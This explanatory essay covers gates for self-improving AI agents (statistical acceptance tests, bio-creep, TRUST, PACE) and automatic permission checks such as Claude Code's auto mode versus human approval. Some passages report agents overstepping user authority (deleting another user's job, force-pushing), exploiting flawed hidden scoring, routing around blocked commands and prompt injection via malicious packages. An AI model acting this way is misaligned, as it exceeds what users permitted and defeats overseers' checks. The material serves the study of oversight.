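Real gates have time limits, and these limits restore a weaker form of the guarantee. Moser and colleagues limit the time for each test, the number of proposals, and the time for producing each proposal. The gate runs the incumbent and every candidate up to the time limit, then picks a candidate that scores higher than the incumbent, if there is one. Every change it accepts therefore raises this bounded score, and it never misses an improvement in that score among the proposals. The limits can vary from case to case, as long as the gate can compute them before it starts. Moser and colleagues have published computer-checkable proofs of this result and of both impossibility theorems.

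If the gate limits each program to, for example, ten minutes, the candidate that runs the gate is no longer a threat. To compute the verdict, it has to run the gate, which runs the candidate for up to ten minutes and also runs the incumbent. The candidate runs out of time before it can output anything, so it scores zero.

For a few tasks, the bounded score is also the true score. Lu studied the automatic repair of small programs with eight inputs, each either 0 or 1. There are only 256 combinations of inputs, so the gate can check them all and is both sound and complete. Lu also compared two proposers that used this gate. One tried repairs in a fixed order and needed 1,094 checks on average, while the other skipped any repair that conflicted with an earlier counterexample and needed about 10. Both could solve the same 2,187 tasks, so reducing the number of checks didn't require a weaker gate.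 With 40 inputs, however, a complete check would have to cover more than a trillion combinations.

When engineers know the structure of a task, they sometimes need far fewer tests. Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, gives an example in which an agent has to learn an unknown rule that adds up some of a whole number's last three binary digits and reports whether the total is odd. Tests on 3, 5 and 6 give the same answers for a rule that uses the last two digits and for a rule that uses only the third from last, although the two rules disagree about the number 1. Tests on 1, 2 and 4 identify the rule for every number. The choice of tests therefore matters as much as their number. For arbitrary programs, however, no general procedure can work out which tests would be enough, even when there are only two programs to tell apart.

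The guarantee for bounded tests also assumes that the gate can calculate the bounded score exactly. A language model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so a run of 200 tasks gives only an estimate of the score. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the Gödel machine's proof with a statistical certificate. The gate's designer must then decide how much evidence to require.

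### How the true score can fall while the measured score rises

Even a gate that measures its bounded score perfectly can make a system worse over many rounds. Moser and colleagues prove this with a chain of updates. Suppose there are ten tasks. The measured score counts correct answers given within a time limit, and the true score counts all correct answers. The original version solves every task too slowly, so its measured score is 0 and its true score is 10. Each update then makes one task fast and breaks another.

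| Version | Correct and fast | Correct but slow | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| After update 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| After update 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| After update 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| After update 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| After update 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The gate accepts all five updates, and each decision is correct by the measured score. It can't detect the losses because the tasks that break were already scoring zero. No candidate refers to itself or exploits a flaw in the gate's code, so this kind of drift can happen without an adversary.

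Whether the final version is worse depends on how long its users will wait. Slow answers are worthless to users who never wait longer than the time limit, so the measured score is the one that matters for them. Users who would wait an hour for a correct answer have lost half of what the system could do.

Moser and colleagues recommend keeping the short time limit for routine decisions and occasionally testing again with a longer one. With enough time, the original version scores 10 and the final version scores 5, so the decline is obvious. The current version should be compared with the last one that passed the longer test, not just with last night's. In this example, a longer test after every second update would limit the loss to two tasks, if the company could still restore the earlier version.

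The longer test can only be run occasionally because it takes so much machine time. Running 200 tasks with a ten-minute limit on each takes at most about 33 hours, while a two-hour limit could take 400. A proposer might also adapt to the schedule of longer tests, and Moser and colleagues leave open how fast the true score could then fall.

A longer time limit doesn't reveal every loss. In the running example, the edit about tests would pass with any time limit, because it makes the agent miss bugs that don't appear in any of the gate's 200 tasks. To notice the problem, the company would need different tasks, such as a sample of the programmers' real work.

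Testing on real work can also make gains accumulate reliably. In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a gate that tests candidates on a sample of users' tasks. It weighs a candidate's gains on tasks the incumbent fails against its possible losses on tasks the incumbent solves. Suppose the incumbent fails a quarter of its tasks, and the candidate's scores on the other three-quarters differ from the incumbent's by up to 4 percentage points on average. If all those differences are losses, they lower the overall score by 3 points. The gate therefore accepts the candidate only if its gains on the failed tasks raise the overall score by more than 3 points plus an allowance for measurement error.

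Cai and colleagues prove that under this rule, the guaranteed gains from successive updates add up with high probability. When the score is nearly perfect, the gate accepts nothing, because the remaining gains are smaller than the losses it has to allow for. The proof assumes that the mix of tasks and the scoring stay the same. The guarantee covers only the score that the gate measures, so updates like those in the table could still pass if the scoring ignores slow answers.

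### How far the theorems apply to real pipelines

The impossibility theorems show that every gate fails on some candidate, but not how often it fails on the candidates that a real proposer drafts. Moser and colleagues say that their results don't rule out self-improvement or useful gates for restricted settings. Schmidhuber similarly notes that Rice's theorem concerns infinitely many cases, whereas a real machine encounters a limited number of events in its lifetime.

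Most engineers have stopped asking for proofs. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) calls the original Gödel machine's proof requirement impractical and relies on experiments instead. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that the success rate of the Darwin Gödel Machine's coding agent rose from 20 to 50 percent on a set of software tasks. It also reports a rise from 17 to 53 percent for another agent, SICA. These gains are large for gates that offer no guarantee, but the scores alone can't show how much better the agents became at other work.

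Real pipelines have time limits and a finite number of proposals, so the positive result for bounded tests already covers them. The gap between the measured score and the true one is therefore probably a bigger practical concern than candidates that refer to themselves. That gap can be hard to close even when the tests are hidden from the agent. Ganesan reports that two of the *Infinity Machine*'s hidden test sets had flawed scoring programs, which could be exploited for a full iteration before the operator fixed them.

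Engineers can also narrow the gap by restricting what the proposer may change. If the proposer can write any text into the instruction file, there are too many possible files to test. But if it can only switch 12 approved instructions on or off, there are 4,096 possible files, and the company could test them all in advance on a broad set of tasks with a generous time limit. The drawback is that the loop could not add useful instructions beyond those 12.

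## How much evidence should a gate demand before accepting a change?

A gate should require more evidence than a higher test score, because scores on a few hundred tasks vary by chance. How much more depends on the harm a bad change could do and on how many good changes the company is willing to reject. Biostatisticians faced this problem when makers of medical software wanted to update their products without a new review each time. Since 2025, several researchers have applied methods like theirs to improvement loops.

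### Why a higher score is not enough

Researchers call a gate like the nightly one in the running example greedy, because it accepts any higher score. Suppose one night's edit makes no difference to the agent's ability. The two versions will still get different results on some of the 200 tasks, say 30, because a language model's results vary from run to run. Each of those 30 is like a fair coin toss, so the candidate has about a 43 percent chance of winning more than half of them and being accepted. If the proposer drafts a useless edit every night for a week, the gate has a 98 percent chance of accepting at least one. Even an edit that loses 17 of the 30 on average gets through almost one time in five.

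*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) observed this with small language models solving school maths problems. Another model proposed one edit to the prompt in each round, and a greedy gate compared scores on the same 40 problems every time. No large improvement was available, yet the gate accepted 13 to 21 edits per run. On 120 separate problems, 72 to 100 percent of the accepted edits brought no improvement. The smallest model ended up 4.9 percentage points worse than it started, while the largest had no net loss.

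A greedy gate can also accept a large loss. Gao and colleagues describe an agent that wrote programs and stopped as soon as it had a runnable one. The proposer told it instead to stop once its program would pass the first example in the problem description. On 40 validation tasks, four scores rose, two fell and 34 stayed the same. The average rose from 60.5 to 64.5 percent, so the gate accepted the edit. On 300 other tasks, the average fell from 75.07 to 67 percent. One of these tasks asked how many days off a year could contain on a planet with seven-day weeks. The first example was a year of exactly two weeks, and the agent now wrote a program that ignored partial weeks when calculating the maximum.

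If the gate uses the same tasks every night, the proposer can also fit its edits to them. In a stress test by Gao and colleagues, the proposer and a greedy gate used the same 20 questions in every round. The average score on those questions rose by 24.44 points, but by the tenth round the score on 100 other questions was 2.15 points lower than at the start. One accepted edit stored a note with the answer to a question about a Lady Gaga remix album. The agent then retrieved this note for a question about a South Korean band, because both questions contained the word "album". The note changed which paragraphs the agent read, so it missed the one it needed. The edit lowered the scores on 13 of the 100 other questions and raised none.

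A larger test set reduces the noise, but halving the noise takes four times as many tasks. A larger set also doesn't stop the proposer from learning what scores well on it.

### Fresh tasks and a lifetime error budget

The Statistical Gödel Machine separates the data for finding a candidate from the data for judging it. Its designers, Wu and colleagues (a different group from the one that traces authority in automated systems), let the proposer use development data as freely as it likes. Once it has chosen a candidate, the procedure is strict:

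1. The gate freezes the candidate, the incumbent, the scoring rule and the statistical test.
2. It sets the level of the test, which is the highest acceptable probability of accepting this candidate if it is no better than the incumbent.
3. It draws fresh tasks and runs both versions on each of them.
4. It accepts the candidate only if the evidence passes the test.
5. It records the attempt as spent, even if the candidate failed or the run crashed.

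The gate tests each change at a significance level taken from an error budget, δ, that covers the whole life of the loop. With a budget of 5 percent, the gate should have at most a 5 percent chance of ever accepting a change that is no improvement. One way to divide the budget is to give attempt number *k* the level α_k = δ/[k(k+1)]. The first attempt then gets 2.5 percent, the second 0.83 percent and the tenth 0.045 percent, so each attempt needs stronger evidence than the one before.

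The proof that the gate stays within its budget is short:

1. If candidate *k* is no better than the incumbent, the test accepts it with probability at most α_k, whatever happened in earlier rounds.
2. The probability that candidate *k* is no better and the gate accepts it anyway is therefore also at most α_k.
3. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. Mathematicians call this the union bound. The probability of at least one such acceptance is therefore at most α_1 + α_2 + α_3 and so on.
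4. Since 1/[k(k+1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k+1), neighbouring terms cancel, and the first *n* levels add up to δ[1 − 1/(n+1)]. This is always less than δ.

The union bound holds even when the events influence one another, as they do here, because each accepted change affects what the proposer drafts next. With a budget of 5 percent, there is at least a 95 percent chance that every accepted change is a real improvement, so that the true score never falls. This assumes that the scoring rule and the mix of tasks stay the same and that the loop cannot alter the evaluator or the record of attempts. The bound does not guarantee that the gate will accept any changes.

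"Fresh" can mean a new random draw from a fixed pool, as long as the gate makes the draw after freezing the candidate. The guarantee then covers only the score on that pool. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a proposer could keep raising that score without getting better at anything else, so drawing new samples from the same pool doesn't solve the problem with the Lady Gaga question.

### Evidence as winnings from a bet

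Some of these gates measure evidence as the winnings of an imaginary gambler. The gambler starts with $1 and bets on the candidate at every task that only one of the two versions solves. If the gambler always stakes half of their capital, a win multiplies it by 1.5 and a loss by 0.5.

If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, each bet is fair at best, so the average capital of many such gamblers can't rise above $1. At most one gambler in 20 can therefore ever reach $20, because if more did and stopped there, their capital alone would lift the average above $1. A gate with a level of 5 percent can thus accept a candidate when the capital reaches $20, which takes eight wins in a row, or 16 wins and five losses. Statisticians call the capital an e-value.

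With an e-value, the gate can check the result after every task and stop as soon as the value is high enough. With an ordinary significance test, checking repeatedly and stopping at the first good result raises the false acceptance rate above the stated level.

ZayxShawn's gate, PACE, works this way, with a level of 5 percent for each candidate. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction that the proposer could remove. A greedy gate accepted three or more edits per run on average, and 30 to 42 percent of them were not improvements. PACE accepted only the removal, and it needed about 18 percent fewer test runs because it could stop early.

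The size of the stake determines which improvements the gate can detect. A gambler who stakes half the capital tends to get richer only if the candidate wins more than 63 percent of the disagreements. A candidate that wins 60 percent is clearly better than the incumbent, but the gambler's capital will usually shrink. With a smaller stake, the gate would detect the improvement, but only after more tasks. In their main numerical experiment, Wu and colleagues therefore divided the capital among four gamblers with different stakes.

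PACE also limits the error for each candidate separately, so errors can accumulate over a long run. If 30 useless candidates each had an independent 5 percent chance of acceptance, the gate would have a 79 percent chance of accepting at least one. Under the lifetime budget, the gambler has to reach $40 on the first attempt and $2,200 on the tenth. A gambler who stakes half the money on each bet needs 19 wins in a row to reach $2,200.

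### What the extra evidence buys and costs

Wu and colleagues measured how often gates make mistakes, using a problem where they could calculate the correct decision. A program estimates the area under a curve by dividing it into strips, and the loop adjusts the number of strips. They used seven possible settings and 36 curves, and scored each setting by the percentage of curves on which the error was at most 0.001. They tested each gate in 2,000 runs of 40 rounds. All but one of the gates first screened the candidate on eight tasks, and the simplest gate accepted any candidate that did better on them.

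| Gate | Runs with at least one change that was no improvement | Final score | Paired tests per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening only | 76.50% | 75.82% | 320 |
| Screening, then a 5% test for each candidate | 0% | 77.68% | 2,634 |
| Screening, then a lifetime budget of 5% | 0% | 77.66% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.22% | 0 |

In every run that went wrong under screening alone, at least one accepted change made the program strictly worse. Yet the final score was less than two points lower than with the lifetime budget, presumably because later changes repaired most of the damage. The lifetime budget required 8.9 times as many paired tests, each of which runs both versions on one task. It also had no advantage here over the 5 percent test for each candidate, which needed fewer tests. When the allowed error was only 0.0001, screening alone made no mistakes and reached the same score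 as the stricter gates did with more tests.

In a second set of simulations, between 3.35 and 3.95 percent of runs had a false acceptance with the 5 percent test, compared with 0.15 to 0.20 percent with the lifetime budget. However, nearly all of the errors the lifetime budget prevented were acceptances of changes with no effect, and it also blocked useful changes. When the largest available gain was 0.10, the gate with the lifetime budget accepted an average of 0.32 improvements per run, compared with 1.30 for the gate with the 5 percent test. These results only weakly support the stricter gate if the final score is the only concern.

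The cost rises steeply when the gains are small. For a simple test with a fixed number of tasks, Wu and colleagues give a number of paired tests that is always sufficient:

n > (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/α_k) + √ln(1/β))²

Here μ is the true gain and β is the acceptable probability of missing it. For a gain of 0.05 (5 percentage points), a lifetime budget of 5 percent and an 80 percent chance of detecting the gain, the formula gives about 8,100 paired tests at the first attempt and 13,100 at the tenth. Ten attempts would take about 113,000 tests in total. If each paired test takes two ten-minute runs of the coding agent, the first attempt alone needs 2,700 hours of machine time. With a gain of 0.10, all of these numbers would be a quarter as large.

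The formula is cautious because it has to work for any pattern of scores between 0 and 1. Suppose the tasks are pass-or-fail, and 10 percent are solved only by the candidate and 5 percent only by the incumbent. By a standard approximation, a paired test then needs about 470 pairs at the first attempt and a little over 1,000 at the tenth. Many companies can afford that, but the running example has only 200 tasks, and with that many the same test would miss a 5-point gain more than half the time.

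For some systems, tests run so quickly that the number required hardly matters. Wu and colleagues also ran their gate on a program that classifies images, and 25,000 paired tests took about half a minute. The first candidate was right where the incumbent was wrong on 3,941 draws, and the reverse happened on 954, so the gate accepted the candidate. The next candidate had gained 0.43 points on the development images, but it lost 401 to 405 on the fresh draws, so the gate kept the incumbent.

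For coding agents, a gate can take so long to run that engineers leave it out. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) presents SEA, an agent system whose gate builds on the Statistical Gödel Machine and adds a correction for edits that change the situations the agent will meet later. On 52 coding tasks, SEA's mechanisms raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one model and from 29 to 34 with another. But Sengupta omitted the gate from those runs because it took too long, so the gains are not evidence that the gate works. It also remains unproved whether the error limit holds when the gate judges an agent on data the agent generated.

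### How "no worse" verdicts can add up to a decline

A gate could require less evidence by accepting proof that a candidate is at most slightly worse, rather than proof that it is better. Drug regulators use such noninferiority tests, which make sense when a change has another advantage, such as a lower price.

In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration proposed letting makers of medical software get an update procedure approved in advance and then install updates without further review. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studied which automatic rules would be safe. It addressed the risk that small permitted losses add up over successive updates, which drug researchers call bio-creep. If each version may be up to 5 points worse than the last, ten updates could in principle lose 50 points even though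 each one passed its test.

One simulation modeled diagnostic software with two scores, the share of sick patients it identifies and the share of healthy patients it clears. Each update lowered one score by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating which score fell, so every two updates lowered both by 1.25 points. A gate that compared each candidate only with the latest approved version approved about nine updates, and both scores fell from about 79 to 72 percent. Gates that compared each candidate with every version approved so far approved about one update, and the scores stayed near 78 percent.

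Comparing candidates only with the original version doesn't solve the problem. In another simulation, the proposed versions improved for a while and then alternately declined and improved. A gate that compared them only with the original ended at 75 percent, because almost every candidate beat the original. The gates that compared candidates with all approved versions ended at 80 percent.

Feng and colleagues also faced a shrinking error budget. A gate that limits errors forever eventually has too little budget left to approve anything, so they limited errors within a moving window of 15 time steps. For companies that want both a permanent limit and fast approvals, they suggest that experts do a thorough review every couple of years, with an automatic gate in between.

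Their guarantees depend on the patients staying much the same. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that this kind of error control can fail when the data change. In a simulation by Feng and colleagues where the ranking of the versions kept changing, their gate ended at 63 percent, while software that never changed ended at 77 percent. A coding agent faces the same risk when programmers start giving it different work.

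### TRUST and the share of bad acceptances

Gao and colleagues' gate, TRUST, also allows small losses but limits a different error. It is meant to keep the share of bad updates among accepted updates below a budget *q*, on average over many runs. An update counts as bad if it lowers the true score by at least a margin ε. In the main experiments, *q* was 30 percent and ε was 10 percentage points.

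Each test uses up some of the budget. If the gate has accepted *R* updates so far, a test at level α uses α/(R+1). After four acceptances, a test therefore uses a fifth of what it would have used before any, because one bad update among five is a smaller share than one out of one. The gate accepts a bad update with probability at most α, and that update then makes up at most 1/(R+1) of all accepted updates, so its expected contribution to the bad share is no more than its test used. Since the tests never use more than *q* in total, the expected bad share is at most *q*. A language model decides how much of the budget to use on each candidate. Its misjudgements can waste the budget but cannot break this limit.

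Gao and colleagues compared five gates on two models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash. They used three benchmarks: HotpotQA (questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles), DROP (reading and simple reasoning with numbers) and APPS (programming problems). Each run had 30 rounds, with up to 40 validation tasks per round from a pool of 200, and they repeated each run five times. They measured the results on 300 other tasks and counted every accepted update that failed to raise the score, which is stricter than the guarantee requires. The table gives averages over the six combinations of model and benchmark.

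| Gate | What it limits | Gain in points | Accepted updates that were no improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Nothing | 23.64 | 45.59% |
| PACE | The chance of accepting each bad candidate | 22.40 | 1.11% |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Hoeffding test | The chance of ever accepting a bad candidate | 2.77 | 0% |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Bernstein test | The chance of ever accepting a bad candidate | 0 | 0% |
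| TRUST | The share of bad updates among those accepted | 24.84 | 2.78% |

TRUST had the largest average gain, but the greedy gate came within 1.2 points of it. One reason is that the researchers deliberately started the agent with a bad harness, which in one case included an instruction to answer every question with the first title on the page. Repairing such a harness brings gains so large that even a lenient gate will keep most of them. The greedy gate later lost some of its gains, and its largest drop within a run averaged 4.96 points, compared with 0.05 for TRUST. For a system that is already good, where most proposals are useless or harmful, TRUST's stability probably matters more than its average gain.

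The comparison puts the Statistical Gödel Machine at a disadvantage. With only 40 tasks, its Hoeffding test requires a measured gain of about 32 points in the first round and 52 in the thirtieth, even though the researchers gave it a generous lifetime budget of 50 percent. It also has to establish an improvement, while TRUST only has to rule out a loss of 10 points. When Gao and colleagues set that margin to zero on HotpotQA with DeepSeek, TRUST accepted nothing either. With a margin of 15 points, 58 percent of the updates it accepted were not improvements. Much of TRUST's success therefore depends on choosing a suitable margin.

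The margin also allows bio-creep, in which losses accumulate over successive accepted changes. TRUST compares each candidate only with the incumbent, so two successive losses of 9 points would not count as errors under its guarantee. Losses did not accumulate this way in the main experiments, but the proof doesn't rule it out. It would be sensible to also compare each candidate with all earlier accepted versions, as Feng and colleagues recommend.

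The proof also depends on an assumption about reused tasks. After ten rounds of 40 tasks from a pool of 200, a gate has used almost nine-tenths of the pool, and the proposer has received feedback on those tasks. TRUST corrects for this with a parameter β, set to 0.01. With a margin of 10 points, this assumes that a candidate whose true loss is 10 points or more will appear to lose at least 8 points, on average, on reused tasks. Nobody can determine the right value of β from the data. In the stress test with 20 questions, the gap between the reused questions and the others grew to more than 26 points over ten rounds. That test reused its data far more heavily, but it shows that the assumption can fail badly. Without fresh tasks, the 30 percent limit therefore depends on a guess about how much the proposer has learned from old ones.

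### Whether to limit any bad change or the share of them

Suppose a loop installs 100 changes over a year. If the gate limits the share of bad changes to 5 percent, the company should expect up to about five bad ones. A lifetime budget of 5 percent instead gives at least a 95 percent chance that none of the changes is bad. This guarantee is much stronger, but it requires more tests and causes the gate to miss more improvements.

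A limit on the share suits small, easily reversed changes, such as edits to the wording of an instruction. If five such edits in a hundred slightly slow the agent down, the other 95 more than make up for it. The lifetime budget suits changes where a single bad one could do lasting damage, such as new weights for a model that customers already use. A company could use both, with a separate gate for each kind of change.

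When the proposer has no good ideas left, the two limits are equivalent. Every accepted change is then bad, so the bad share is 100 percent in any run that accepts something. To keep the average share at 5 percent, the gate can accept changes in at most 5 percent of runs. A limit on the average also allows some runs to go very badly. With a limit of 30 percent, three runs in ten could accept only bad changes, provided that the other seven accepted no bad ones.

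Neither limit depends on how much harm a bad change does. Wu and colleagues say their guarantee doesn't bound catastrophic losses, and an accepted change that ruins the agent counts the same as one that makes no difference. Both limits also apply only to the score the gate measures, so a change that removes a safeguard can pass if the score goes up. In the running example, demanding more evidence of the same kind would only make the gate more likely to accept the edit about tests.

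## Who catches more dangerous actions, a person or an automatic check?

In an experiment with 1,053 people, an automatic check blocked 89 percent of dangerous commands and the people blocked 13.6 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Those people were clicking through a long series of routine requests. In other experiments, reviewers did much better when they had fewer decisions to make and could see what each action would lead to.

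The experiment tested action checks, which must allow or block a command within seconds. Claude Code used to ask users for permission before most commands and file edits. In August 2026, Anthropic began to replace this default with "auto mode", in which a second model reviews the actions instead.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and the company's documentation page *Permission modes* describe the procedure:

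1. Rules set by the user or the company come first. A rule can allow an action, block it or require a person's approval. Auto mode ignores rules so broad that they would allow any code to run, such as one that permits every Python command.
2. Actions that only read files, and most edits to files inside the project, go ahead without further checks.
3. A fast filter examines everything else, including shell commands and web requests. It answers only yes or no, and its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
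4. If the filter flags an action, the model examines the same material again, this time reasoning step by step before it answers.
5. If this second stage also objects, the action doesn't run. The agent receives a reason and can look for a safer way to do the job.
6. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

If the check returns no verdict, for example because a request timed out, Claude Code blocks the action.

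Anthropic tuned the check mainly to catch overeager actions, where the agent tries to help but does more than the user would approve. In one case, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job". The agent searched the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though that job might have belonged to someone else.

### Why the check ignores the agent's explanations

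The check receives the user's messages, the project's instruction file and the agent's actions, but none of the agent's prose. An agent might write that the user had implicitly approved a deletion, and this could mislead the checking model. Claude Code also withholds the contents of web pages and files that the agent has read, because attackers can hide instructions in them, which is called prompt injection.

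Anthropic tested the check with other combinations of inputs. It caught fewer overeager actions when it also received the agent's prose and the results of the agent's actions. When it received only the actions, without the user's messages, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked actions users had plainly asked for.

Without the agent's prose, the check can't always determine where a name came from. If an agent deletes a job called abc123 and the user never mentioned that name, the agent may have looked it up or invented it. *Intent Contracts* (2026) points out that the check also loses the agent's stated reason for choosing an action. The paper proposes that the planning model have no tools and instead submit a short statement of intent, which a trusted program treats as a claim to verify.

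In the running example, the instruction file is a weak point because the action check reads it and the proposer edits it every night. The company therefore needs the nightly gate to protect the action check as well as the agent.

### What the second stage gains and loses

Anthropic measured both stages on real actions by its employees' agents and on simulated data thefts:

| | Harmless actions blocked (of 10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions allowed (of 52 real ones) | Data thefts allowed (of 1,000 simulated ones) |
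|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage examines only the actions that the first-stage filter flagged, so it can release those but can't catch any that the filter missed. Adding it can therefore only lower false rejections and raise false acceptances. Of the flagged actions, it released about 95 percent of the harmless ones and 11 percent of the overeager ones, by these figures.

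This is a good trade if dangerous actions are rare. If 10 of every 10,000 actions were dangerous, the fast filter alone would block about nine of them, along with some 850 harmless actions. The two stages together would block about eight, along with some 40 harmless ones. Five out of six blocks would still be mistaken, but after most of them the agent would only have to try again, without taking up anyone's attention.

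The 17 percent figure is uncertain because it rests on about nine misses among 52 actions. By a standard calculation, the true rate could be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. The 52 actions also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so they exclude any harm that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but was wrong about what the user had permitted. For example, one user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the check treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the project's recorded history.

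Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested an early version of auto mode on requests that were deliberately vague about how far the agent could go. Auto mode let through 81 percent of the actions that exceeded the user's authority, partly because 93 of the 253 actions that changed something were edits to project files, which never reach the check. When the usual command was unavailable, agents often got the same result by editing a file. Even among the 160 actions that reached the check, it missed 70.3 percent of the excessive ones and blocked 31.9 percent of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17 percent, because ordinary requests are less ambiguous.

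OpenAI's Codex, a rival coding agent, relies more on a sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits what the agent's commands can reach. A reviewing model judges only requests to act outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. After the seven refusals, the agent found a safer way four times and asked the user three times. Under the old system, a person would have had to answer all 720 requests. The reviewer blocked 90.3 percent of overeager actions in a synthetic test, but testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands.

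### When the agent keeps trying

Letting an agent try again after a refusal makes false rejections less harmful, but it also gives a dangerous plan more chances to get past the check. Suppose the agent tries three ways to do the same forbidden thing, and the check has a 17 percent chance of missing each attempt. If the misses are independent, there is a 43 percent chance that at least one attempt gets through. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents are designed to look for another path after a refusal.

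Claude Code's limit of three blocks in a row cuts such attempts short. The limit of 20 blocks per session is more likely to affect an agent that does nothing wrong. If the check blocks 0.4 percent of harmless actions, such an agent will reach it after about 5,000 actions on average. Anthropic says that repeated blocks usually mean the check lacks information about the systems of the company using it.

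These limits matter less when nobody is there to ask. Anthropic originally had Claude Code end an unattended run once it reached either limit. According to the current documentation, the blocked action still doesn't run, but the agent carries on working. An improvement loop can therefore keep testing the check all night. A company that wants the old behaviour would have to count the blocks itself and halt the loop at the limit.

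### The August 2026 experiment

To compare people with auto mode, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects. They knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic then gave auto mode the same commands.

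| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers blocked 143 commands and auto mode blocked 937. Requiring approval from both for each command would have stopped 943, only six more than auto mode alone.

Even testers who met the dangerous command early in a session blocked it only about 17 percent of the time. Those who had already answered 50 or more requests blocked it about 5 percent of the time, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people, and the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

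The experiment shows how people handle one kind of decision, approving a single command in the middle of other work. The testers had nothing of their own to lose, and a developer might look harder at a command that could delete a week's work. But people who know they are being evaluated may also be more careful than usual. Anthropic doesn't report how often reviewers rejected harmless commands in this experiment, and a reviewer who refused every command would have scored 100 percent. The other measurements suggest that auto mode rarely blocks harmless actions, but those measurements come from different data.

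Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with auto mode. This result points the same way, but users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

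Anthropic sells the product that did better, and Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, wants more independent confirmation of the company's claims about prompt injection. He accepts that asking people to approve every few steps doesn't keep them safe. He describes a malicious software package whose instructions tell the agent to download some model files before running the tests. The download command looks routine, but the code it fetches is harmful. A person who read only the command would probably miss this too.

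### Approval fatigue

People who have to approve too many requests stop reading them, a problem researchers call approval fatigue. Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission requests. This doesn't prove that they are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything was harmless. Their settings are better evidence of carelessness. By June 2026, about 48 percent of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let the agent run any shell command or any program in a language such as Python. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

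*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had allowed actions to run without approval. In 31, the approval request didn't show what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains.

Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to help. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the others. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who didn't (70 against 43 percent). The gap remained after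 the researchers adjusted for how often and how long the developers had used agents. The developers reported their own habits, and the survey can't show what causes them.

### What people catch when they can see the consequences

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people who don't work in software supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group of 34 people decided whether to allow each action and blocked 59.6 percent of the excessive ones.

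For a second group, a model allowed eight harmless actions and passed the other ten to the participants. Those ten included all seven excessive actions, and the participants approved 46 percent of the excessive ones. A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They mostly chose "ask me", and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about.

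Some of these approvals may have reflected preferences rather than mistakes. In the first group, 88 percent let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but few people would mind, while only 21 percent let it announce publicly that they were travelling.

The danger is harder to see when it comes from a combination of steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice data into a report and then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, so a request that shows only this step doesn't reveal the problem.

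Their experiment gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and varied what the volunteers saw:

- With a short description of the action, they approved 55 percent of the unsafe requests.
- With the exact details of the action as well, they approved 43.3 percent.
- With the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps added, they approved 32.5 percent.
- With the same facts arranged around a statement of the action's consequences, they approved 24.2 percent.

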